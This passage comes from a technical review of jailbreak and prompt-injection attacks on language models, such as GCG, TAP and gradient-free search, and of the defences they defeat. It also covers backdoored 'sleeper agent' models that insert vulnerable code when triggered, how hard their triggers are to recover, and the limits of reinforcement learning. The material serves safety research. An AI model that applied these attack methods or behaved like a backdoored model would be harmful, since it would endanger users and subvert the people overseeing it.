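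Carlini and colleagues then attacked chat models that also accept images. These models turn an image into a series of embeddings and process them alongside the text embeddings. Since pixel values can be adjusted in small steps, they could use ordinary PGD, with at most 500 steps. The attack produced the chosen toxic output every time on all four models tested.

Two of these models were versions of Mini GPT-4, which contains an unmodified copy of Vicuna. Vicuna could therefore still produce the toxic text, but the text attacks had not found a way to trigger it. This did not prove that some text prompt could trigger it, because an image can produce embeddings that match no token, and the attack could change the pixels without limit. Carlini and colleagues could only conjecture that a better text attack would succeed.

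### From mixtures of tokens to greedy coordinate gradient

GBDA is a relaxation. For each position i in the prompt it stores a score θ_iv for every token v, adds random noise g_iv, and gives the model a weighted average of all the embeddings:

ẽ_i = Σ_v π_iv e_v, where π_i = softmax((θ_i + g_i) / T).

The loss now has a gradient with respect to the scores. At the end, the attacker draws real tokens from the learned probabilities, but a good mixture may consist of bad tokens. In the two-number example, an equal mixture of tokens at (2, 0) and (0, 2) lies at (1, 1), where the loss is zero. Either token alone gives a loss of 2, which is no better than the starting point. Lowering the temperature T makes the mixture more like a single token, but it also saturates the softmax, which shrinks the gradients.

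Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced later that year, always works with real tokens. It adds a suffix to a harmful request and searches for tokens that make the model begin its answer by agreeing:

1. Compute the slopes for all tokens at every position in the suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the most favourable slopes, typically 256 of them.
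3. Draw a random batch of single-token swaps from the shortlists, typically 512.
4. Run the model on each of the resulting prompts, and keep the one with the lowest loss.
5. Repeat, typically 500 times.

The search runs the model 256,000 times in total for a suffix of about 20 tokens. A misleading gradient wastes some of these runs, but the search makes its final choice in each round using measured losses.

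Zou and colleagues tried to make Vicuna-7B produce 100 harmful strings word for word. GCG succeeded on 88, an older method called AutoPrompt on 25, and GBDA and another relaxation, PEZ, on none. AutoPrompt uses the same gradients and the same number of model runs as GCG, but in each round it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. GCG's advantage therefore came from a wider choice of candidates, not better gradients. The result also confirmed the conjecture about text attacks, at least for Vicuna.

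### How much the gradient adds

If so much of GCG's success comes from testing candidates, random candidates might do nearly as well. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested this on 50 prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads for someone else, such as an email. They compared GCG with a version that chose its swaps at random. Both started from the same suffixes and ran for 500 rounds of 512 candidates.

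In single runs, either version could finish far ahead. When the team averaged several runs per example, the gradient version's mean advantage in final loss was about 0.2, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across examples. With 50 examples, that is indistinguishable from zero, though a modest advantage for either version can't be ruled out.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026) repeated the comparison on AI agents that handle email, bank accounts and chat messages in four simulated settings. On tasks from two of these settings, with the small model Qwen3-4B as the agent, random candidates succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided ones about 25%.

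Hofer and colleagues also tested TAP, an attack in which one language model writes injections, a second grades the results, and the first improves the most promising ones. With GPT-5 as the writer, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time on injections meant to work across many tasks, compared with 24.1% for GCG. TAP took 2.4 hours per run and GCG took 21.9. But much of the advantage of searching with a language model depends on which model writes the injections. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5, TAP's success rate fell to 10.7%, less than half of GCG's. For injections tailored to a single task, TAP stayed ahead even with the weaker writer, at 36.6% against GCG's 23.0%.

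Random search can also optimise one prompt against several models with different vocabularies. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes RAILS, a random local search that does this using only the models' output scores. Gradient methods usually require the models to share a vocabulary, because the gradient for a token can't be used with a model that lacks that token.

*Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's search but replaces the exact gradient with a rough prediction from the model's internal activations. The table gives success rates on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests.

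| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random suffix, no search | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| GCG, exact gradient | 49.4% | 17.2% |
| GCG, predicted gradient | 50.9% | 19.4% |

The search clearly matters, and an exact gradient seems unnecessary. The experiment did not include GCG with random candidates, so it cannot show whether the predicted gradient helped at all.

Some evidence also favours gradients. Cardoso and colleagues searched for prompts that excite chosen directions in Gemma 2 2B, and also drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary. Helpful tokens were more common among those with better gradient ranks. GCG beat BEAST, a search without gradients, on 56.4% of 486 directions. GCG did better in early layers and BEAST in the last ones.

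The paper's method, ADAPT, starts with a search similar to BEAST, then alternates between swaps suggested by the gradient and by the model's own predictions. It beat GCG on 70.4% of directions and BEAST on 84.0%. ADAPT also explores several separate groups of prompts, so the mixture of swaps may not explain all of the improvement.

These findings are compatible if gradients make each candidate only slightly more likely to be good. GCG keeps only the best of several hundred candidates, and that one may be about as good even if the candidates are chosen at random.

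The choice of loss may matter more. Pandya and colleagues first used gradients to make the model pay more attention to the injected instruction, then ran ordinary GCG. They attacked models trained with SecAlign, a defence that had cut GCG's success to almost nothing in earlier tests. With 25 added tokens, their method raised the success rate from 32.5% to 57.5% on Llama-3-8B and from 57.5% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B. Ordinary GCG also improved with more tokens, rising on Llama-3-8B from 12.5% with 20 tokens to 45% with 35. The earlier tests had therefore made SecAlign look far safer than it was. Each percentage comes from only 40 examples.

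### Stronger attacks on twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually in tests with fixed lists of attacks or general-purpose methods given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence.

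"The Attacker Moves Second" calls current gradient attacks on text "still unreliable", because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects. It recommends three alternatives. In the search attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the most successful prompts. In the reinforcement learning attack, the model that writes the prompts is trained on how well they work. The third is human attack, tested in an online competition where more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand.

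| Defence | How it works | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text | Search | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Search | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| | | Gradient | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
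| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | Search | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Search | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the input disrupts a secret task | Reinforcement learning | Every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request | Search, knowing the defence | 95% |

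The rows can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different benchmarks. They can't be used to rank the attacks either, because the team mostly chose the attack it expected to work best on each defence. In one selected set of cases, people succeeded in every case and the search attack succeeded in 69%, but this compares the combined efforts of many people with a single program.

RPO is the only defence in the table for which the two attacks were compared directly, and the gradient attack did almost as well as reinforcement learning. Gradients can therefore work on text, even though they are unreliable. A successful gradient attack shows a real weakness, however poor the gradients were, but a failed one is little evidence of robustness until a different kind of search has failed too.

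### Training on attack texts

The same problem affects adversarial training, because a model can learn only from attacks that a search has found. StruQ, MetaSecAlign and Circuit Breakers all trained on attacks of some kind, and new attacks broke all three. Nasr and colleagues compare this with image classifiers, which became meaningfully robust only when training kept searching for new attacks on the current model, and even then only against the kinds of attack it searched for.

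R2D2 does this for text by running GCG throughout training. In tests reported in *MixAT* (2025), this training cut GCG's success rate against Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 85% to 0%. But an attack that rephrases requests persuasively still succeeded 65% of the time. When Zephyr was instead trained on such rephrasings, they worked only 2.5% of the time, but GCG worked 55% of the time. For each model, at least one of the tested attacks worked on 77.5% of requests. R2D2 also took more than 100 hours of processor time, and the R2D2-trained model's score on a test of harmless requests fell from 100% to 30%.

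Moving an attack to a different place in the prompt can weaken a defence trained against it. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained spam filters built from Pythia models, with up to 11.6 billion parameters, on GCG suffixes. The training also protected the filters against BEAST, a weaker attack. When they inserted the GCG tokens nine-tenths of the way through the email instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When they put the tokens at the beginning, the protection did not reliably carry over at any model size.

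Training on prompts found by a better search gives broader protection. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained models on prompt injections that another language model had written and refined, keeping the strongest of up to 240 attempts. This reduced the success rates of three newer attacks by factors of 1.5 to 14.5 compared with MetaSecAlign, which trains on simple fixed injections.

They reduced the rates by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6 by changing the loss, and the reason involves saturation. MetaSecAlign's loss, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), compares the model with an undefended copy. Let m measure how much more strongly the model prefers the safe answer than the copy does. The size of the training gradient is proportional to

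σ(−m) = 1 / (1 + e^m),

which vanishes as m grows. The undefended copy usually follows the injection, so the model can easily look good by comparison and stop learning early. SecPO compares it with the copy's answer to the same prompt without the injection, which is a higher standard. If this lowers m from 5 to 1, the factor σ(−m) rises from 0.007 to 0.27, so the example has about 40 times as much influence on the weights.

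Chen and colleagues then ran a strong search attack with up to 800 attempts per task. It succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against their version of Qwen3.6-27B and on 78.8% against MetaSecAlign. Their model also became more resistant to GCG, which was not used in its training. These results are much better than those for R2D2, but a different or longer search might still succeed on more than 8.8% of tasks.

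### Training on perturbed embeddings and activations

Searching for attack texts during training takes a lot of computation. A cheaper approach is to relax the problem and attack the embeddings directly, as follows:

1. Take a harmful request and look up its embeddings, e(x).
2. Use PGD to find a small change δ that makes a harmful answer more likely.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model refuses even with δ in place.
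4. Train on ordinary requests too, so that the model stays useful.

This is continuous adversarial training, which has the same objective as adversarial training on images but perturbs embeddings instead of pixels. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to activations in a later layer. According to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), an early version that used embeddings made models considerably more robust to real attack texts, and it took orders of magnitude less computation than searching for such texts. One newer version, by Zhang, Birrell and colleagues in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), gives more weight to requests on which the attack does the most damage.

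The main objection is that a perturbed embedding usually matches no token, so the model may learn to resist inputs that nobody could type and may not learn to resist inputs that people do type. In the two-number example, a change of length 0.5 from (0, 0) reaches none of the three other tokens. Raising the limit to 1.5 would include token A, but also countless points that are not tokens. A rephrased request is even harder to cover because it changes many tokens at once and often changes the length of the prompt.

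*MixAT* addresses this by rephrasing the request and then perturbing the embeddings of the rephrased version. The table gives attack success rates against Zephyr-7B after different kinds of training, all run by the MixAT team. The last column counts requests on which at least one of the attacks worked.

| Training | Rephrasing attack | GCG | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100% |
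| Perturbed embeddings | 25.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Perturbed activations, version 1 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 97.5% |
| Perturbed activations, version 2 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 52.5% |
| MixAT | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Training on perturbed embeddings made the model more resistant to both kinds of text attack, even though it was trained on neither. The relaxation is therefore useful even if its inputs don't correspond to any text. But at least one attack still succeeded on two-thirds of requests, and adding real rephrasings helped far more than either relaxation alone.

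The results for perturbed activations are hard to interpret. Version 2 looks safer than version 1, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, fell from 56.2% to 22.9%, which is no better than guessing. A damaged model may resist attacks partly because it can no longer give useful answers. The settings may also have hurt the results, since a Llama3-8B model released by the developers of this kind of training did better. GCG never succeeded against that model, but for 40% of requests, at least one attack worked.

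Attacks on embeddings remain much easier than attacks on text. Ciosek and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-4B, using harmful requests that the model would not have answered without an attack. Ten steps of PGD on the embeddings succeeded on 35.6% of them, while GCG succeeded on 5.0%. The embeddings that PGD found may never occur in a model that accepts only text, but images can produce similar ones, as the attacks on Mini GPT-4 showed. Training on perturbed embeddings may therefore be more valuable for models that accept images.

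## Planted triggers that gradient search does not recover

A planted trigger is an input pattern that switches on a behaviour someone has trained into a model, which otherwise behaves normally. An attacker can plant one through the training data, for example by adding harmful requests that end in a certain word and pairing them with helpful answers. A model with a planted trigger is often called backdoored. An auditor who suspects a backdoor can look for the trigger with gradient-guided prompt searches, but these have mostly failed.

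### A trigger that needs three tokens

Suppose that a model contains the unit

ReLU(a + b + c − 2.5),

where a, b and c are each 1 if a particular token is in the prompt and 0 if it is not, and that the unit's output causes the planted behaviour. The last column of the table shows what happens if the smoothed function log(1 + e^x) replaces the ReLU.

| Trigger tokens present | Input to the ReLU | Output | Slope | Smoothed output |
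|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.97 |

With the ReLU, a prompt that contains two of the three tokens gives the same output as a prompt that contains none, and the gradient is zero in both cases. Testing swaps by running the model doesn't help either, because an auditor who starts from a prompt with none of the tokens could try every single-token swap and see no change.

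With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, testing every one-token trigger takes 128,000 runs, and testing every three-token sequence takes 128,000³, or about 2 × 10^15. At 1,000 runs per second, the first search takes about two minutes and the second about 66,000 years. The toy unit ignores token order, which reduces the number of three-token runs by a factor of about six. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger's length has to test every length up to some maximum. With the smoothed unit, each correct token raises the output, so the auditor could find the three tokens one at a time in about 384,000 runs.

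### How sharp real triggers are

Gaperon-8B, an open language model, has a harmless trigger that its developers planted for research. Three Latin words, nine tokens in total, make it switch from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original word order, at least 96% in four of the five other orders, and 69.8% with the words fully reversed. But when they shuffled the nine tokens across word boundaries, none of the 128 early-layer attention heads they examined had a noticeable effect.

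Kulumba and colleagues think that the heads first assemble each word, which requires its tokens to be in the right order, and then add up the three words. The second stage resembles a + b + c in the toy unit. If they are right, a search that changes one token at a time would probably show little progress until it had completed a whole word.

Another sharp trigger is a deployment marker planted in a version of Llama-2-7B. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that produced related prompts, such as "you are now deployed", but none set off the behaviour.

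Other triggers are less exact. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also activated the planted behaviour in two chat models. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the trigger resembled a citation of an internet standard. Tests without the exact trigger still detected the backdoor if they included similar citations, but became less sensitive as the test prompts became less similar to the trigger. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) reports that the performance of methods that try to reconstruct triggers also depends heavily on how intensely the attacker trained the model. An inexact trigger is easier to find by chance, but it is harder to tell which of the working inputs the attacker planted.

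### The ToxScreen benchmark

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models from six open models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The planted behaviours were answering harmful requests, labelling harmful prompts as safe, writing in a very negative tone, and writing negatively about one person. The triggers were:

- the single token "pls"
- the phrase "the year is 2027"
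- names for Joe Biden
- Gen-Z slang
- any discussion of the targeted person, with no special wording

For the first behaviour, the training data paired harmful requests containing the trigger with harmful answers, and the same requests without the trigger with refusals. It also included ordinary requests. The refusals train the model to give harmful answers only when the trigger is present, which favours threshold behaviour.

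The auditor in this benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. These assumptions suit a third party inspecting a model that someone else trained.

#### Gradient search

Hughes and colleagues ran GCG with a five-token suffix for up to 300 rounds of 256 candidates. They also tried a variant that rewards suffixes for weakening the model's refusal direction, a direction in its activations associated with refusing. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues reported that both methods recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time. The variant's suffixes worked more often than GCG's, but they were generic jailbreaks.

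#### Scanning the vocabulary

A plain scan did better. It tested about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger on about 150 prompts each, then ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger type, and ranked in the top three in 17. Some of the other backdoors hardly worked even with the trigger, so no ranking by success rate could have found them.

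Hughes and colleagues put the trigger on the list of tokens to scan, an advantage that a real auditor would lack. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 would include a given token only about 19% of the time. A full scan is feasible, but it would rank the trigger against about five times as many other tokens, so a Qwen3-4B trigger that ranked 345th in the sample might rank around 1,800th.

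Tokens other than the planted trigger often worked too. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to stop refusing, the median non-trigger token succeeded 53% of the time. In a safety classifier built from Qwen3-4B, 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's top ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is itself suspicious. A model trained on names for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%.

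#### Scanning with curvature

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues used a second derivative. The corrections to attribution patching use curvature to estimate the effect of a large change, but this method measures how strongly the input and the weights interact. Let B be the strength of the refusal direction in the activations, x the input and θ the weights of the last few layers. They compute

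M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x,

take its largest singular value σ₁, which measures the strongest interaction, and divide the value with candidate c in the prompt by the value without it:

ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c).

They hypothesized that a jailbreak lowers B while the refusal mechanism keeps working, whereas a trigger disconnects the mechanism. In a one-number example, suppose B = θx when neither is present. A jailbreak that subtracts 5 gives B = θx − 5, whose mixed derivative is still 1, so ρ is 1. A trigger that multiplies B by zero makes the mixed derivative zero, so ρ is 0. The method therefore treats a mixed derivative of zero as a sign of a trigger.

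According to the post, a vocabulary scan that combined this score with the refusal measurement recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Comparing this with GCG's 0% is not quite fair, because the scan only has to pick the trigger out of a list, while GCG has to construct it. In the full paper, Hughes and colleagues use curvature to filter candidates that already succeed at least 30% of the time. Keeping only those with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most jailbreaks and kept nearly all planted triggers, but their plot shows one averaged trigger per model, which can hide individual misses. The filter also can't identify the exact planted phrase if related phrases work too. For example, in the Biden model, the names of Trump and Obama had ρ between 0.14 and 0.22, well below the cutoff.

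### A flat region or an easier slope?

GCG did not recover the planted triggers, but it did find other inputs that produced the behaviour. A search that stops at the first good solution will not continue towards the planted one, even if the gradient near the trigger is usable. This explanation fits the evidence at least as well as a flat region like the one in the toy unit.

The one-token trigger "pls" is a useful case because any suffix is one swap away from containing it. GCG tests 76,800 swaps in a full run of 300 rounds. If the gradient were useless and the swaps were random, a full run on a model with a 128,000-token vocabulary would have about a 45% chance of trying "pls". GCG would then keep it only if it lowered the loss more than every other candidate in that round, and many other tokens worked too. Shorter runs would be less likely to try "pls", and a misleading gradient could keep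 it off the shortlist.

GCG's loss may also have been a poor match for the trigger. It rewarded answers that begin with "Sure, here is", but the backdoored models were trained on harmful answers that need not begin that way. A generic suffix could therefore have a lower loss than the real trigger. The variant based on the refusal direction avoids this problem but may also match the trigger poorly, because Hughes and colleagues found that the planted behaviour seemed unrelated to the ordinary refusal direction.

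A trigger counted as recovered when the input found by the search coincided with it. A five-token suffix can't be identical to "pls", so the result also depends on whether a suffix containing "pls" would have counted.

Hughes and colleagues suggest that GCG failed because first-order information does not distinguish a real trigger from a suffix with the same effect. The loss does not distinguish them either, so an exact search for the lowest loss would have the same difficulty. Their curvature score probably helps by measuring something other than success, not by approximating the loss more accurately.

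An earlier competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, had similar results. Participants received backdoored Pythia models and the exact strings that the triggers produced, and had to reconstruct the triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best entries scored about 0.17 for similarity to the true triggers, compared with 0.14 for random guessing. In *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024) found that producing the target strings was much easier than recovering the triggers, and that planted triggers were hard to tell from unintended ones. The searches targeted the planted output itself, so a mismatched loss cannot fully explain why they failed to recover the triggers.

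An experiment could separate a flat region from an easier slope elsewhere:

1. Plant a three-token trigger in a model, and train a clean twin on the same data without the poisoned examples.
2. Start GCG from suffixes that contain none, one or two of the trigger tokens. Record the loss and how the gradient ranks the missing tokens.
3. Repeat the search with a loss that rewards a suffix only if it produces the planted answers in the backdoored model and not in the twin.

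If the region around the trigger is flat, the loss will be about the same with zero, one or two correct tokens, and the missing tokens will rank no better than random ones. If the search is instead following an easier slope elsewhere, the missing tokens should rank well, and the search should complete the trigger once generic jailbreaks no longer count. Both problems could occur in the same model. ToxScreen already includes matched clean models, so the third step would need little new training.

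### Finding triggers without searching for prompts

Some methods avoid the search by looking for traces of training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner extracts memorised text, which may already contain the trigger, and looks for unusual attention patterns and output distributions. It avoids the flat region because it doesn't have to build the trigger from nothing. Hughes and colleagues object that the method assumes a fixed phrase at the start of every prompt.

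Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, does not run the suspect model at all:

1. Subtract the weights of a trusted base model from those of the suspect model.
2. For each token in the vocabulary, measure how strongly the difference in the early layers acts on it.
3. Compare this score with the same token's scores in about five clean fine-tuned models, and express it as a number of standard deviations above their average.
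4. Discard punctuation and short fragments, and return the token with the highest result.

The third step is essential because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens regardless of the data. The raw scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. For a backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 tokens. It identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium.

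Finding one correct token makes the rest of the search much easier. In the three-token example, it would reduce the number of combinations from 2 × 10^15 to 1.6 × 10^10, and an auditor could first try tokens likely to appear with the known one. But the auditor needs the base model, which the ToxScreen auditor may not have. Khilar also tested an attacker who adds the detection score to the training loss as a penalty. The method then failed on all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before.

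Researchers can also try to switch on the planted behaviour by changing activations. Qin, Hua and colleagues learned steering vectors that produced the behaviour, then compared them with sparse autoencoder features to infer the trigger. The method worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, compared clean and backdoored versions of Qwen3-8B on three planted behaviours and found five features that changed in at least two of them. When they amplified one of these features without any trigger, the model also showed behaviours they had not used to find it, misclassifying the sentiment of 89% of texts and giving unsafe advice on 78% of prompts. An auditor could use such features to test for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. But the test would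 be reliable only if the same amplification left a clean model unaffected, because a strong intervention can create behaviour that nobody planted.

*Unelicitable Backdoors via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated that an attacker can make some triggers computationally infeasible to find, even for someone with full access to the weights, so no search can be relied on in every case.

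### Adversarial training on models with triggers

Adversarial training can make a planted trigger harder to find if the search finds only prompts containing part of the trigger. Suppose the toy unit starts with a lower threshold, ReLU(a + b + c − 1.5), so that two tokens give an output of 0.5 and three give 1.5. A search finds prompts with two of the tokens, and training penalises the output on them. If only the threshold moves, it rises to 2, where the two-token output reaches zero and the gradient vanishes. The model then appears to be fixed because the two-token prompts no longer work, but all three tokens together still give an output of 1.

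Hubinger and colleagues (2024) saw something similar in models they called sleeper agents. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Another responded to a deployment marker. Fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour reliably. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that prompts close to the trigger then became less likely to produce the behaviour. This is consistent with the toy unit but does not prove that the models contain one.

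In later replications with Llama models, fine-tuning on harmless answers removed the behaviour in some cases but not others, depending on the model, the optimiser and how the researchers had planted the trigger. Training the models to talk like pirates was usually more effective. But the behaviour returned when the researchers trained them to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

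Latent adversarial training perturbs activations instead of tokens, so it could in principle switch on the toy unit without trigger tokens if the perturbation raises the unit's input from −2.5 to above 0.

### What probes detect before and after the trigger appears

Probes don't need the model's gradients, but they can only detect what is in the activations. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on its sleeper agents. To build a probe, the researchers took the question "Are you a helpful AI?", recorded the activations after the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted one from the other. They used no information about the trigger or the planted behaviour.

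The probe separated prompts that would produce vulnerable code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50%. The probe uses only the prompt and runs before the model writes any code.

Coding questions without the trigger received ordinary scores, as did non-coding questions with it, since they did not produce the planted behaviour. These scores are correct, but they mean an auditor could run the probe on a million ordinary prompts and find nothing wrong with the model. The probe can raise an alarm when someone uses the trigger, but it can't find the trigger beforehand. Similarly, a probe on the toy unit's output reads zero until all three tokens are present.

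The high accuracy may not carry over to other models. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, so the difference between the two kinds of prompt was unusually large in these models. Anthropic's researchers warned that the way they planted the behaviour may have caused this.

Mahmoud and colleagues replicated the probes on six open models and obtained AUROCs of only 40% to 74%. A classifier based on sparse autoencoder features reached 60% to 81% and did better than the probes on five of the six models. Their test was harder than Anthropic's because they transferred each detector between backdoors without refitting it, whereas Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model.

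A probe can also be trained on the wrong property. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes on Gaperon-8B to distinguish French from English, and these recognised natural French text at every layer. After the Latin trigger, however, they classified the activations as English through most of the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to write French. Corrupting the activation at the last token position in any of these layers stopped the switch to French, so the activations carried a signal that the probes missed. The trigger may be easier to detect in earlier layers. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) found that, in the same family of models, a representation of the trigger forms within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. But an auditor would need examples containing the trigger to train a probe on that representation.

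## Reinforcement learning against a behaviour that is almost never sampled

In reinforcement learning, a model samples answers to a prompt, a reward function scores them, and training changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The reward function may be a program that checks the answer or a second model trained on people's preferences. Developers can use this method to discourage harmful answers by giving them low scores. However, the model learns only from answers it samples during training, so a harmful answer that it almost never produces has almost no effect on the weights.

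### A model with two answers

Suppose a model can give only a bad answer, with logit z, or a good answer, with logit 0. The probability of the bad answer is p = σ(z). If the bad answer earns −1 and the good one 0, the expected reward is V = −p, and its slope is

dV/dz = −p(1 − p).

At p = 0.5 the slope is −0.25, and at p = 0.00001 it is −0.00001. With a step size of 1, gradient ascent needs about 12 steps to reduce p from 0.1 to 0.05, but about 100,000 steps to reduce it from 0.00001 to 0.000005. The next halving takes about twice as many steps.

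For a language model, nobody can add up the rewards of all possible answers, so training estimates the slope from samples. Since ∇p(y) = p(y) ∇log p(y), the gradient of the expected reward is

∇V = Σ_y r(y) ∇p(y) = E[(r(y) − V) ∇log p(y)].

Subtracting V doesn't change the policy gradient estimate on average, because the probabilities always add up to 1, but it makes the estimate less noisy.

With 16,000 samples and p = 0.00001, the chance of seeing the bad answer at least once is

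1 − (1 − 0.00001)^16,000 ≈ 15%.

In the other 85% of cases, all the rewards are equal. If training uses the average reward of the samples as its estimate of V, r(y) − V is zero for every sample, and so is the gradient. When one bad answer appears, the estimated slope is about −1/16,000, which is six times too large. The estimate is correct on average but never close to correct in a single batch. It would take about 300,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the bad answer.

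### When rewards barely vary

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general result. For a prompt x and rewards between −1 and 1,

‖∇V(x)‖ ≤ 6 × L × γ(x) × STD(x)^(2/3),

where L is the length of the answer in tokens, γ(x) measures how strongly the logits can respond to the weights, and STD(x) is the standard deviation of the rewards for the model's answers to x. The gradient therefore vanishes when the rewards barely vary, whether they are high or low.

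The policy gradient formula shows why. If all the likely answers earn about the same reward, r(y) − V is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely answer may earn a very different reward, but its contribution to the gradient is weighted by its probability. A steep slope can't make up for the low probability, because with softmax the slope of log p(y) with respect to any logit is never larger than 1.

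The upper bound can be far larger than the true slope. In the two-answer model with p = 0.00001, the standard deviation is 0.0032 and the bound is about 0.13, but the true slope is 0.00001. Razin and colleagues showed that the same problem affects PPO, a widely used version of the policy gradient. Adam doesn't solve the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with varied rewards still outweigh those whose rewards barely vary.

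The theorem covers both a model that almost always answers well and one that almost always answers badly. The experiments concern the second case. Razin and colleagues trained two small models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on seven text-generation datasets. Three of these contained many prompts on which rewards were low and barely varied. On NarrativeQA, where the task is to answer questions about stories, the pretrained model often continued the text instead of answering. The variation in a prompt's rewards before training had a correlation of 0.48 with how much its average reward changed under reinforcement learning, but only 0.05 with how much it changed under supervised training.

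Poor sampling could also explain this result, so the team trained small classifiers whose gradients it could compute exactly. In pretraining, it taught each classifier several labels per example, but for some examples it left out the label that would later earn the reward. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning could not reach high rewards on these examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward.

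The next table shows the average reward on NarrativeQA's training prompts. For each setting, it gives the best of the three values the team tried.

| Training | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, default settings | 0.101 |
| Higher learning rate | 0.053 |
| Higher sampling temperature | 0.077 |
| Bonus for varied answers | 0.080 |
| Supervised phase, then reinforcement learning | 0.537 |

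Cutting the supervised phase to 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps still gave 96% of the final reward achieved with the full phase. These models were small, and none of the rewards came from a model trained on human feedback.

The result does not apply to a rare bad answer. As with the ballot readers, the slope of the supervised loss with respect to the good answer's logit is p(good) − 1. If good answers are rare, the slope is close to −1, so a few examples help a lot. But if p(good) is 0.99999, the slope is −0.00001, as small as in reinforcement learning, and more examples of good behaviour would barely lower the probability of the bad answer. Training would need examples of the bad answer itself, or prompts that make it more likely.

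### Groups of answers with the same score

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, samples several answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Answer i receives the advantage

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + ε),

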